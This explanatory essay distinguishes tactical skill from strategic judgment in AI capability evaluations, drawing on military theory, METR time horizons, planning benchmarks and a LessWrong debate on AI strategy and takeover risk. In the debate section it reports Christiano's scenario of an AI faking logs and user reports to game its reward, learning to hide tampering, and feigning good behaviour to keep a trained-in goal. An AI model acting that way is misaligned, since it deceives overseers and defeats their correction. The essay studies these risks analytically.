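# Telling tactical skill from long-term strategic judgment in AI capability evaluations

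## What tactics, strategy and deep uncertainty mean in a test of AI

Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do. Developers run them before releasing a model, and governments and outside researchers run them too. Many now test agents, which are language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) that act repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and see the results. Evaluators have agents play strategy games, solve planning problems, carry out long software projects and run simulated companies. Readers often take a high score as evidence of strategic ability, but whether it is depends on what produced the score.

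Suppose an agent runs a small shop for a year, with instructions to make as much money as it can. It wins every negotiation with suppliers, pays them on time, and keeps perfect stock records. But it is buying DVD players, which nobody in town wants. By March the storeroom is full, and the agent is still buying because the price keeps falling.

The agent showed *tactical skill* in the bargaining, which means finding good actions in the present situation when the goal and the measure of success are given and feedback comes soon. The goal was a low price, and the supplier answered within the hour. Paying on time and keeping accurate records is *execution*, which means carrying out a chosen plan correctly, step after step. The agent lacked *strategic judgment*, which means choosing, keeping and revising a direction over a long period when feedback is late, information is partial and the right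 model of the situation is unknown. Picking DVD players in January may have been a forgivable guess, but staying with them in March was worse because by then the unsold boxes were evidence against that choice.

The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction a century ago. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he observed that producers have to estimate both the future demand for their goods and the results of their own operations. The shop agent got only the second estimate right. Knight also listed separate ways in which people differ, including their ability to judge future events, to plan for them, and to carry out the plan.

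### Clausewitz on tactics and strategy

Tactics and strategy are military terms. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined tactics as the theory of using military forces in combat, and strategy as the theory of "the use of combats for the object of the war". The distinction depends on whether a choice concerns how to fight or what the fighting is for, not on size or duration. In his example of a march, sending a column along one side of a river is strategic, because it carries the intention to fight on that side if a fight comes, while splitting the column so that it marches more conveniently is tactical. He admitted that some acts count equally well as either, and held that tactics and strategy are intertwined in time and space but remain different activities.

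Strategy in this sense need not choose the final goal. In an 1809 addition to an earlier manuscript, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, Clausewitz gave strategy the task of selecting the intermediate goals that connect tactical success to the aim of the war. The shop agent had a similar task, because its owner had set the final goal of making money and left open everything between the single purchase and the year's profit. Clausewitz argued that a merchant cannot set aside the gain from one transaction as if it were safe, and that in war too only the sum total decides what a single advantage was worth. The gain from a cheap DVD player likewise depends on the year's total.

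Clausewitz also thought strategic decisions were harder to make than tactical ones, because of uncertainty rather than complicated ideas. A commander sees at least half of a tactical situation directly, but in strategy nearly everything is conjecture, some of it wrong, so the strategist has to stay with the army and keep changing the plan. He also noticed that observers easily credit the wrong ability. Critics called Frederick the Great's campaign of 1760 a strategic masterpiece because of its flanking marches. Clausewitz thought the idea of such marches was commonplace. He admired the king's judgment of how much to attempt with a small army, and his execution of difficult marches with hungry troops under the enemy's guns.

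Clausewitz, however, was classifying activities, not mental abilities. Tactics and strategy could be different activities and still draw on the same skill, and whether they require separate skills is disputed for AI as well.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Much of the difficulty of strategic judgment comes from not knowing the odds. Knight used *risk* for situations where the distribution of outcomes is known, either by calculation or from past statistics, and *uncertainty* for situations where it isn't, usually because the case is too unusual to group with others. If one delivery in ten arrives late, the shop agent faces a risk and can work out how much spare stock to hold. The agent faces uncertainty when it has to judge whether the town will want a product that no local shop has ever sold.

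*Deep uncertainty* extends the idea. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study of long-term policy (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), applies the term when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of three things: the right model of how the main forces affect one another, the probabilities to use in it, and the value of the possible outcomes. If the shop agent cannot tell whether customers care about price or novelty, it does not know the right model. If it settles on novelty but has no idea how fast tastes change, it lacks the probabilities. If one of the shop's two owners wants quick cash and the other wants a good name in ten years, they disagree about the value of the outcomes.

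Lempert and colleagues advised looking for *robust* strategies, which do reasonably well against the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best strategy under a single forecast. They found that robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning that they change as information comes in. For the shop, this might mean ordering a few units of five different products and waiting a month. But a single test run plays out only one future, and in it the cautious agent will probably finish behind some rival that bet everything on the product that happened to sell. A ranking based on single runs can therefore favour agents that gamble. Averaging over many runs with different hidden conditions removes much of this problem.

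A simulated shop has a correct model, which its designer knows but the agent being tested may not. Deep uncertainty therefore depends on both the situation and what the decision-maker knows about it, and it can decrease as the decision-maker learns. An agent that has played the same simulator fifty times, or whose training data included the rules, may face only ordinary risk.

Deep uncertainty also differs from *partial observability*, in which the agent sees only part of the state of its environment. A poker player cannot see the other players' hands but knows which cards the deck contains and how likely each deal is. This kind of hidden information makes a game hard, but it doesn't put the model of the game in doubt.

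### A long task is not necessarily a strategic one

The word *horizon* can mean either how far ahead a decision's consequences reach or how long a task lasts. Most measurements concern the second. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, the fewest effective actions an optimal policy would need to finish. By that definition, an agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple step hasn't done a long task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) also note that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, and conclude that no single step count defines a long task. Their example is a simulated vending business whose runs exceed 20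 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) although the decisions are simple.

The best-known measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that this is how long an AI can work alone. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, since a thousand people could split them up. But METR designs the tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so somebody has already decided what is worth doing.

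*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of the measure, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that it makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. The essay also argues that problems tend to be easier when their success criteria are known in advance, and that AI companies can train on such criteria directly. It allows that famous open problems in mathematics are an exception. Human time can still be a useful measure of what agents can finish, but it is weak evidence about how well they choose a direction, because the tasks mostly don't require it.

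Reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from rewards) has a more exact way to describe how far ahead consequences matter. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an *effective planning window* as roughly the smallest number of steps an agent has to look ahead, ignoring all later rewards, to act optimally. If a thousand-move game has a window of three, a player who looks only three moves ahead can play all of it perfectly, so the game's length tests little except stamina.

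So length and strategic demand vary separately, and all four combinations occur:

| | Low strategic demand | High strategic demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Long task** | Fixed goal: translate a large accounting program into another programming language until every existing test passes | Open goal: run the shop for a year and decide what it should sell |
| **Short decision** | No lasting consequences: accept or refuse one offer for ten lamps | Lasting consequences: sign an exclusive five-year contract with one supplier this afternoon |

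The categories overlap somewhat. A long translation project usually includes an early design choice that helps or hinders the programmer for months. Lasting consequences alone don't make a decision strategic, though. Choosing between two five-year loans with published fixed rates binds the shop for as long as the supplier contract does, but the owner can make that choice with a spreadsheet.

### What evaluators run and record

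To run a shop, a model needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and time limits. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also counts planning aids and the rules for retrying and stopping as part of the harness. A harness can therefore do some of the strategic work. For example, one that shows the model a table of unsold stock every Monday prompts it to reconsider its plans, while a simpler harness would leave the model to do so unprompted. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accordingly treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and harness together.

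A *trace* is the full record of an agent's queries, notes and actions during a run. The guide distinguishes it from the *outcome*, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. For the shop, the outcome is the bank balance, while the trace would show whether the agent looked at its sales figures before reordering.

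A *baseline* is a simple reference player that evaluators compare an agent against. It might follow a fixed rule, follow a greedy policy (always take the best immediate gain) or do nothing. For example, the DVD merchant would have done better by doing nothing.

When agents play each other, evaluators often report an *Elo rating*, a measure of relative strength. The difference between two players' ratings corresponds to an expected share of wins. On the usual scale, a 200-point lead means an expected share of about 76%. The rating depends on the pool of opponents and does not show how a player won.

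### One score, several abilities

A final score combines several abilities, so it cannot by itself show which of them produced it, and agents with equal scores may perform very differently once conditions change. Suppose two agents each buy 1,000 items, sell what they can at \$10 apiece and end the year with a profit of \$1,000. The first bargained the cost down to \$6 an item but chose its items badly and sold only 700. The second paid \$9 an item and sold all of them. If every supplier then charged a fixed price of \$9 and nothing else changed, the first agent would lose \$2,000 and the second would still earn \$1,000.

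Psychologists who design tests treat this as a matter of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61.2% aimed to measure an ability with several parts. They recommend measuring the parts separately. Researchers often skip that step and report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, a habit that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises. The same confusion also occurs in tests that don't involve agents. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) examined a civil service examination used as a test of logical reasoning and found that it also demands considerable competence in several other abilities.

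Part of the mixture can be separated with a suitable experiment. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran every model in their study under every harness, several times each, and split the average score like this:

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ the effect of model $m$, $\beta_h$ the effect of harness $h$, $\gamma_{mh}$ the extra effect of that pairing, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ the variation between repeated runs $\sigma$. On the medical tasks tested, the harness and the pairing together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. But the method doesn't separate tactics from strategy. A model's skill at bargaining and its judgment about what to sell both go into $\alpha_m$, and running more harnesses won't separate them. Separating them requires tasks that vary in how much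 of each ability they require.

Luck also affects results, especially those of strategic decisions. Knight remarked that a person's record of judgments reflects both a fairly stable quality of judgment and accident, and that we have no way to separate the two, although errors tend to cancel out over many decisions. A shop agent may negotiate four hundred times in a year but choose its line of goods only twice, so we can learn a lot about its bargaining from a year's results but very little about its strategic judgment.

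A *dangerous-capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires additional safeguards. Evaluators may place a system above a threshold it hasn't reached if they mistake tactical skill or the effect of a helpful harness for strategic judgment. They may also place a system with good judgment below a threshold it has already passed if clumsy execution lowers its score.

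## The dispute over whether strategic skill is separate and how much it is worth

Confusing tactical skill with strategic judgment does little harm if the two always improve together, or if extra strategic judgment is worth very little. Writers on AI risk disagree about both conditions, and much of the argument began with a 2022 essay and the comments under it.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, responds to the fear that an AI system with long-term goals of its own would overpower humanity. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone might build such a system, but they doubt that it would win. Its opponents would be people using AI tools without long-term goals, such as tools that write software or design bridges. They therefore imagine a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive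 and AI engineers and advisers, the other with AI in every position.

Their distinction between short-term and long-term goals is similar to the one between tactical skill and strategic judgment. A goal is short-term if someone can evaluate the finished product on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a program that has to meet a specification. A plan to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Winning at chess is short-term by this definition, even when it involves sacrificing a queen, so a superhuman chess engine is not a counterexample to their argument.

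### Chaos and long-range plans

Barak and Edelman claim that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the consequences of a decision reach further ahead. Forecast errors grow with distance until even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, heavy computation beats simpler methods for days to weeks, and then the advantage disappears. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to work on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not impossible to answer. If business and politics resemble the weather, even a clever planner would mostly waste effort by mapping out moves and countermoves years ahead.

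Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied on the forum LessWrong that this misapplies chaos theory. If a typical chaotic system's possible states stay within bounds, it settles into a pattern where each state occurs with a fixed frequency, and knowing where it began no longer helps predict it. Temperatures in a town behave roughly like this, but Kosoy argued that wealth and technology don't, because they have kept growing over long periods and are still far from any physical limit.

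Barak answered that the future can be split into a predictable part and a chaotic part. He argued that a fairly simple baseline approximates the predictable part well, while the chaotic part is noise over the long run and disrupts complicated rules more than simple ones. Kosoy found this suspect without a more rigorous statement. In a later comment in the same thread, she described many processes running at once at different speeds, with the fast ones feeding into the slow ones. A planner can therefore start from a slow process and work backward to what to do now. For example, a toy shop owner can't know which toy children will want in three years, but can expect more children if builders are putting up four hundred family houses across the river. The owner can work back from that to a lease near the new school, then a loan, then spending less on stock this month.

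A small model illustrates how much depends on the speed of change. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a forecast keeps a fraction $r$ of its value with each step into the future, so that after $n$ steps it keeps

$$V(n) = r^n$$

With $r = 0.9$, the forecast keeps 35% of its value after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50, so planning 50 steps ahead is hopeless. With $r = 0.99$, it keeps about 60% after 50 steps, and planning that far ahead is quite reasonable. Part of the dispute is therefore about which variables matter and how fast they change, since Barak and Edelman could be right about toy fashions and Kosoy about the number of children.

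Extra skill enters the model as a higher $r$. Suppose a better forecaster halves the loss at each step:

| | 10 steps ahead | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast variable, ordinary forecaster ($r = 0.9$) | 34.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Fast variable, better forecaster ($r = 0.95$) | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| Slow variable, ordinary forecaster ($r = 0.99$) | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| Slow variable, better forecaster ($r = 0.995$) | 95.1% | 77.8% | 60.6% |

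The better forecaster's lead is largest about 13 steps ahead for the fast variable and about 138 steps ahead for the slow one. So the model produces the middle zone that Barak and Edelman describe, where skill helps most, but it is roughly ten times further ahead when the variable changes ten times more slowly.

Barak's answer to Kosoy also fits the model. If everybody can extrapolate the slow variables about equally well, then everybody has $r = 0.99$, and a cleverer planner gains nothing from the variables' predictability. Slow change makes long plans possible, but it makes superior planners valuable only if the slow variables are hard to identify or forecast. Both sides relied mostly on analogy to argue about whether they are.

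The model leaves out the planner's ability to correct course. Someone who reviews a plan every month needs forecasts that hold until the next review, rather than for fifty steps, and must be able to notice when the plan has failed. Chaos ruins elaborate fixed plans, but it probably makes this kind of revision more valuable, which is also why Lempert and colleagues favoured adaptive strategies. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore counts against detailed long-range planning, but much less against the part of strategic judgment that involves changing direction.

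### Quick feedback and the advantage of AI

Barak and Edelman expected AI's advantage to lie in work with quick feedback, partly because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a system may get its reward only after a long series of actions. If every action carries some chance of a dead end, the share of attempts that reach a reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the series, by the same arithmetic as for the forecasts. With a one-in-ten chance of a dead end at each action, about 35 in 100 ten-step attempts succeed, but only about 1 in 200 fifty-step attempts do. The problem was manageable in chess because there are few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which is impossible when running a company.

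They concluded that AI would be more useful as an adviser than as a chief executive. An adviser can justify each recommendation by a measure that people understand, such as market share when it proposes selling a product at a loss. A strategy beyond human understanding would have no short explanation and would succeed only if the firm stuck to it for a long time, so the firm would have to trust it blindly. They thought sensible boards were unlikely to do so.

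Barak and Edelman's optimism about short-term AI has held up well. *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, a June 2026 post on a personal blog, mentions that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May, and mathematicians can check a disproof as soon as they have it. But some of the work they call short-term includes a good deal of strategy. One reader of their essay objected that Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about shapes, when it was not obvious that the outline would be useful. Perelman later turned it into a proof that mathematicians could check, but nobody could have checked beforehand that the outline deserved years of work.

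Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably be in short, well-scoped decisions, and he shared the doubts about an AI outwitting humanity with elaborate schemes. He disagreed about how much safety these points provide. Suppose a company has an AI write its software and rewards it for results, such as low resource use and good reports from users in the first hour. Good code does well on these measures, but so does code that doctors the logs and fakes the reports. When the company discovers the tampering weeks later, it trains the AI not to do it again. The AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people will later discover, which would give it a long-term goal that nobody intended.

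An AI with that goal could do serious harm even if it planned no better than a person, because it would use its superior short-term skills to cover its tracks. Christiano made what he called a wild guess of a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept to roughly the methods of the time. He also described a system that picks up some long-term goal during training and then behaves well so that further training won't change the goal. This would require only subhuman long-range reasoning, and he gave about a 25% chance that it soon becomes a serious problem and resists simple fixes.

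One commenter objected that companies would bear the costs of tampering themselves, as they do with shoddy accounting, and would notice enough of it to become alarmed. Christiano replied that a company can often train away a problem as soon as it is common enough to cost money, but he worried that this training might only teach the AI to hide the problem better.

### Leaders and their test scores

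Barak and Edelman also used human leaders to argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership. If it were, they argued, chief executives and politicians would come from the top 0.1% of the population in cognitive ability. They cited data from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men's army entrance examinations. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and members of parliament about 0.7, both well below that level. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean but earned a third as much as those chief executives.

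Christiano considered this the weakest part of the essay. He argued that different cognitive abilities are only modestly related, that experience matters a great deal, and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. Another commenter pointed out that if anything besides intelligence matters for a job, selecting for that other quality will lower the average intelligence of the people who get the job, even if each of them would do better with more intelligence. In the Swedish figures, scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for the middle group and 0.85 for the largest. This counts slightly against the view that extra skill soon stops mattering, although large companies may just prefer candidates who look clever.

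Another problem with using these scores is that a cognitive test typically sets short problems with known answers, which makes it closer to a test of tactical skill. If people with moderately high scores run large companies well, they presumably have some other ability that the test misses. So the figures support the claim that strategic judgment is a separate skill better than they support the claim that it is worth little. Barak and Edelman could accept this, because they bet that AI's advantage would lie in processing large amounts of information. But an evaluator still has to find out whether AI has the other ability too, because data about Swedish men can't show that.

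Barak didn't deny that leaders have talent, but he thought their success depended on a match between the person and the situation. He noted that Steve Jobs triumphed at Apple but failed with NeXT. Kosoy replied that the same could be said of a mathematician who proves a brilliant theorem and then makes no progress on another problem. She thought a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results.

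### Strategic capacity as the ability to watch

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a LessWrong post by benwr from early 2025, takes nearly the opposite position. benwr proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. This requires at least an accurate model of how people and groups behave, social skills such as persuasion and coalition building, and the ability to plan and gather resources over years while adjusting to events. benwr expects existential risk from AI to begin no sooner than agents reach human level in these respects, and probably soon afterwards. In benwr's view, other weaknesses hardly matter, since an AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube, for example, can pay someone who can.

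Barak and Edelman doubted the value of superior intelligence in social matters, and invited anyone who disagreed to try talking a dog out of a bone. A commenter answered that people are clearly better than other dogs at getting a dog to give up a bone, since a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

benwr would consider humanity to have lost on the day someone creates an agent that neither has goals compatible with human interests nor operates under enforced limits on its capabilities. Ozzie Gooen, who had written a post of his own about AI systems in the role of intellectuals, objected that a small agent on his laptop could meet that description and achieve nothing. He also guessed that early strategic agents would have only a limited advantage over people, who would by then be using plenty of other AI. benwr seemed to him to assume that an AI with good strategy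 would quickly dominate all human efforts, and he found that very suspicious.

benwr replied that the term refers to action in a real situation, and that being better at strategic reasoning isn't enough. An agent on a laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups, and an AI inside a perfectly sealed simulation has no strategic power at all. Gooen agreed that an AI with superhuman strategy and \$10 billion could do a fair bit of damage. But he suspected that even the most strategically capable groups of humans are not all that powerful, especially without many resources.

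This reply preserves the claim but makes strategic capacity harder to measure, because the definition now includes money and access as well as skill. Giving an agent a bank account could make it more dangerous in benwr's sense without changing its judgment. A simulated company can test at most some of these components. Another commenter noted that the standard also rises as better AI tools strengthen human groups, so AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever overtaking them. benwr accepted that people might stay ahead this way but didn't rely on it, because AI agents could copy many of the same improvements.

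In a related discussion, Gooen said he expects strategic ability to arrive piecemeal and be of limited help for some time. He imagines "idiot savants" that make a lot of money in coding or finance while reasoning badly about other important things. He loosely guessed that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective per year. He also thought narrow training would supply many of the gains people expect from great strategy. For example, much of the difficulty of building a large codebase is keeping enough context in memory.

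### Making AI more strategic on purpose

*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, proposes deliberately improving AI's strategic ability, though this seems reckless if that ability is what makes AI dangerous. AI systems with enough strategic competence might recognise that rapid self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI, is too dangerous because they aren't yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. They could then persuade people to pause it and help them do so. The AI systems would work with people instead of unilaterally refusing the work, a behaviour companies could probably train out of them.

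The post cautions that the approach suits someone who is fairly confident that AI near human level is aligned and who worries about what comes later. If those systems are misaligned, better strategy will help them take over. One commenter objected that plenty of strategically competent people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the ability to coordinate the world. Another thought that better general reasoning might be enough for an AI to see the danger.

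The proposal also depends on how separate strategic skill is. According to *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, high-level strategy resembles philosophy because reality gives little or no feedback, so training has to rely on human evaluations. But it may be much easier to improve than philosophy, because the target is clearer and it is continuous with lower-level strategy, which developers can train more easily. One commenter expected strategic competence to largely follow general capability. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a June 2026 interview from the research organisation Forethought, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and the computer engineer Wei Dai discuss whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

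Moorhouse and his colleague William MacAskill have also called for better strategic reasoning in AI. *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* supports the general aim but finds no explanation of why this would help safe AI more than unsafe AI. It proposes measuring desirable qualities alongside harmful ones. For instance, a researcher could measure how much a gain in probabilistic consistency (giving probabilities that fit together) also increases a model's tendency or ability to deceive.

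### What each position predicts

These writers didn't specify tests to settle their disagreement, but their positions imply different results. If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI's lead over a simple baseline should eventually shrink as its decisions have longer-term consequences, even if the number of decisions stays the same. On Kosoy's view, the lead can last where the outcome depends on capital, technology or other things that accumulate slowly. An evaluator could run the same agents in two versions of a simulated market, one where early investment compounds over the years and one where every season starts from scratch.

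benwr's position predicts that results on strategic tasks, given equal resources, would tell an evaluator more about an agent's likely power in the world than an average over all its abilities. Some agents would be dangerous despite glaring weaknesses. Gooen would expect uneven scores across different kinds of strategic task, and modest benefits at first for the firms that use such agents. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on a high strategic score at all. It predicts tampering with measurements, possibly by systems that plan no better than people do, and an evaluator who looked only for brilliant long-range plans would miss it.

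If strategic competence follows general capability, models should rank about the same on strategic tests as on tactical ones, and a separate strategic test would add little. If strategic competence lags, a new model could be far better than its predecessor at coding but hardly better at choosing what to build. The February 2026 proposal also implies that aligned models would warn against rapid self-improvement more often as they became better strategists. Asking models for their opinion would be a weak test of this, because a model can repeat such warnings from its training data without reasoning its way to them.

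Testing Barak and Edelman's claim about the two firms requires a comparison group of people who use the same AI as a tool. An AI chief executive might beat a fixed rule or a person working without AI, but still lose to people using that AI.

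## Planning problems and long tasks with a fixed goal

The dispute over strategic skill relied mostly on analogy, but since at least 2022 researchers have been testing how well language models plan. Most of their tests fix the goal in advance so that a computer can check the answers.

### Planning benchmarks

A classical planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a list of actions, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot hand can move one block at a time. A problem might start with a red block on top of a blue one, and the goal might be to have the blue block on top of the red one. Any list of moves that reaches the goal is a correct plan, and a program can check it by carrying out the moves.

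*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) contains problems of this kind, modelled on those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. Most earlier claims that language models could plan came from common-sense tasks, which a model may solve by repeating a plan from its training data. The models of the time did badly on PlanBench, even at producing a plan that worked.

That finding is out of date. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) puts PlanBench's longest plans at 47 actions. Its own benchmark requires plans of hundreds of actions, and the best models of 2025 solved most of it.

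HeroBench is a simple role-playing game with 70 locations, 25 monsters and 208 items. Each task is to defeat a particular monster or make a particular item. To beat a strong monster, the character needs good equipment, which it has to make from ingredients. Some ingredients come only from mining or from killing weaker monsters. The model receives all the information at the start and writes a program containing every action. A simulator then runs the program, and the model cannot correct it. The easiest tasks take about 40 actions on average, and those at the ninth difficulty level take about 660.

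Choosing the equipment is a matter of arithmetic. For each type of damage, an attack of strength $a$ with a bonus of $b$ percent, against a monster with a resistance of $r$ percent, does this much damage per turn:

$$d = a\left(1 + \frac{b}{100}\right) - a\,\frac{r}{100}$$

A fire sword of strength 20 with a 10% bonus does 16 points of damage to a monster with 30% resistance to fire. An air sword of strength 18 with no bonus does 18 points if the monster has no resistance to air, so the weaker sword is the better choice. The problem is hard because there are many combinations of weapon, armour and jewellery, and each piece may need its own chain of ingredients.

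Anokhin and colleagues counted errors in choosing equipment separately from errors in carrying out the plan, such as gathering too little ore. Here are the results for four of the models, as shares of 180 tasks:

| Model | Solved | Wrong equipment only | Wrong equipment and execution errors | Execution errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7% | 26.1% | 32.2% | 3.3% |
| o3 | 60.6% | 21.7% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
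| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 8.3% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Grok-4 | 91.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

(The remaining failures include programs that wouldn't run.)

Anokhin and colleagues conclude that finding the right equipment is harder for the models than carrying out the plan. The figures for o3 fit this conclusion well, but GPT-5's are less clear because its rates of 8.3% and 5.6% represent only 15 and 10 failures out of 180 tasks. Counting the two kinds of error separately still helps explain why o3 did better than GPT-4.1. o3's success rate was 29 percentage points higher, but the two models failed about equally often through equipment choice alone. Much of o3's lead came from the tasks where GPT-4.1 made both kinds of error.

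In a harder version, the character starts unskilled and has to practise on simple goods before making advanced ones. GPT-5's success rate on the most difficult tasks fell from 55% to 15%, and Grok-4's from 80% to 65%. Anokhin and colleagues then added decoys, attractive items that the character can't make because the world lacks an ingredient. The decoys had little effect on either model's success rate. The models are all from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the pattern of errors is probably more informative now than the scores.

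The harness affected scores here too. GPT-4.1-mini solved 15% of tasks at the third difficulty level by itself and 60% in a setup where one agent broke the task into parts and another criticised the plan. With extra specialist agents, it solved only 10%.

These tasks resemble strategic work in that feedback comes late, since the model learns nothing until the whole plan has run. But the model has complete information, the rules are known and fixed, and somebody else has chosen the goal. The ban on corrections also removes any need to revise a plan. Anokhin and colleagues defend the ban as realistic for work where mistakes are serious or irreversible, and it does stop a model from getting by on trial and error. A shop agent tested this way would have to write out all of the year's orders at the start of the year, using a correct list of what every customer was going to want.

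### How METR measures a time horizon

Planning benchmarks usually measure a task's length by counting actions. METR's time horizon uses human working time instead, so it can put quite different kinds of work on one scale. METR calculates the time horizon in four steps.

1. It collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer.
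2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of two and eight hours this is four hours, so one slow person matters less than in an ordinary average.) Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs that scored well by cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.

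The curve can take this form:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the agent's chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. A hypothetical agent with a horizon of eight hours and $\beta = 1$ would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of thirty-two-hour tasks.

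The estimates rose quickly in 2026 but became much less precise. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the newest models had nearly saturated the suite and that the human times for many of the longest tasks had been guessed rather than measured. METR warns on its own page that any figure above 16 hours from that suite is unreliable.

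On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new measurements of public models' ability to do work relevant to AI research. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

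METR cautions that the tasks behind these numbers are "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that a program can't score. The people it times also know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

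Results from real workplaces also suggest caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data on everyday research inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam used a general capability index to estimate what METR would have found, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Everyday research may also include tasks that nobody could complete. But these distortions would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

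### Reliability can lengthen the horizon by itself

Messiness aside, a longer time horizon needn't involve better choices at all. Suppose that a task has $H$ steps, that an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, that mistakes are independent of each other, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then

$$P(H) = p^H$$

This is the same arithmetic as for the dead ends in reinforcement learning. Setting the chance to one half and solving for the number of steps gives

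$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-p}$$

The approximation holds when mistakes are rare. Since the error rate $1-p$ is in the denominator, making a tenth as many errors lets the agent go about ten times as far:

| Success per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

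Nothing in the table depends on strategic judgment. A shop agent might order DVD players throughout and still move from the first row to the last by making far fewer typing mistakes.

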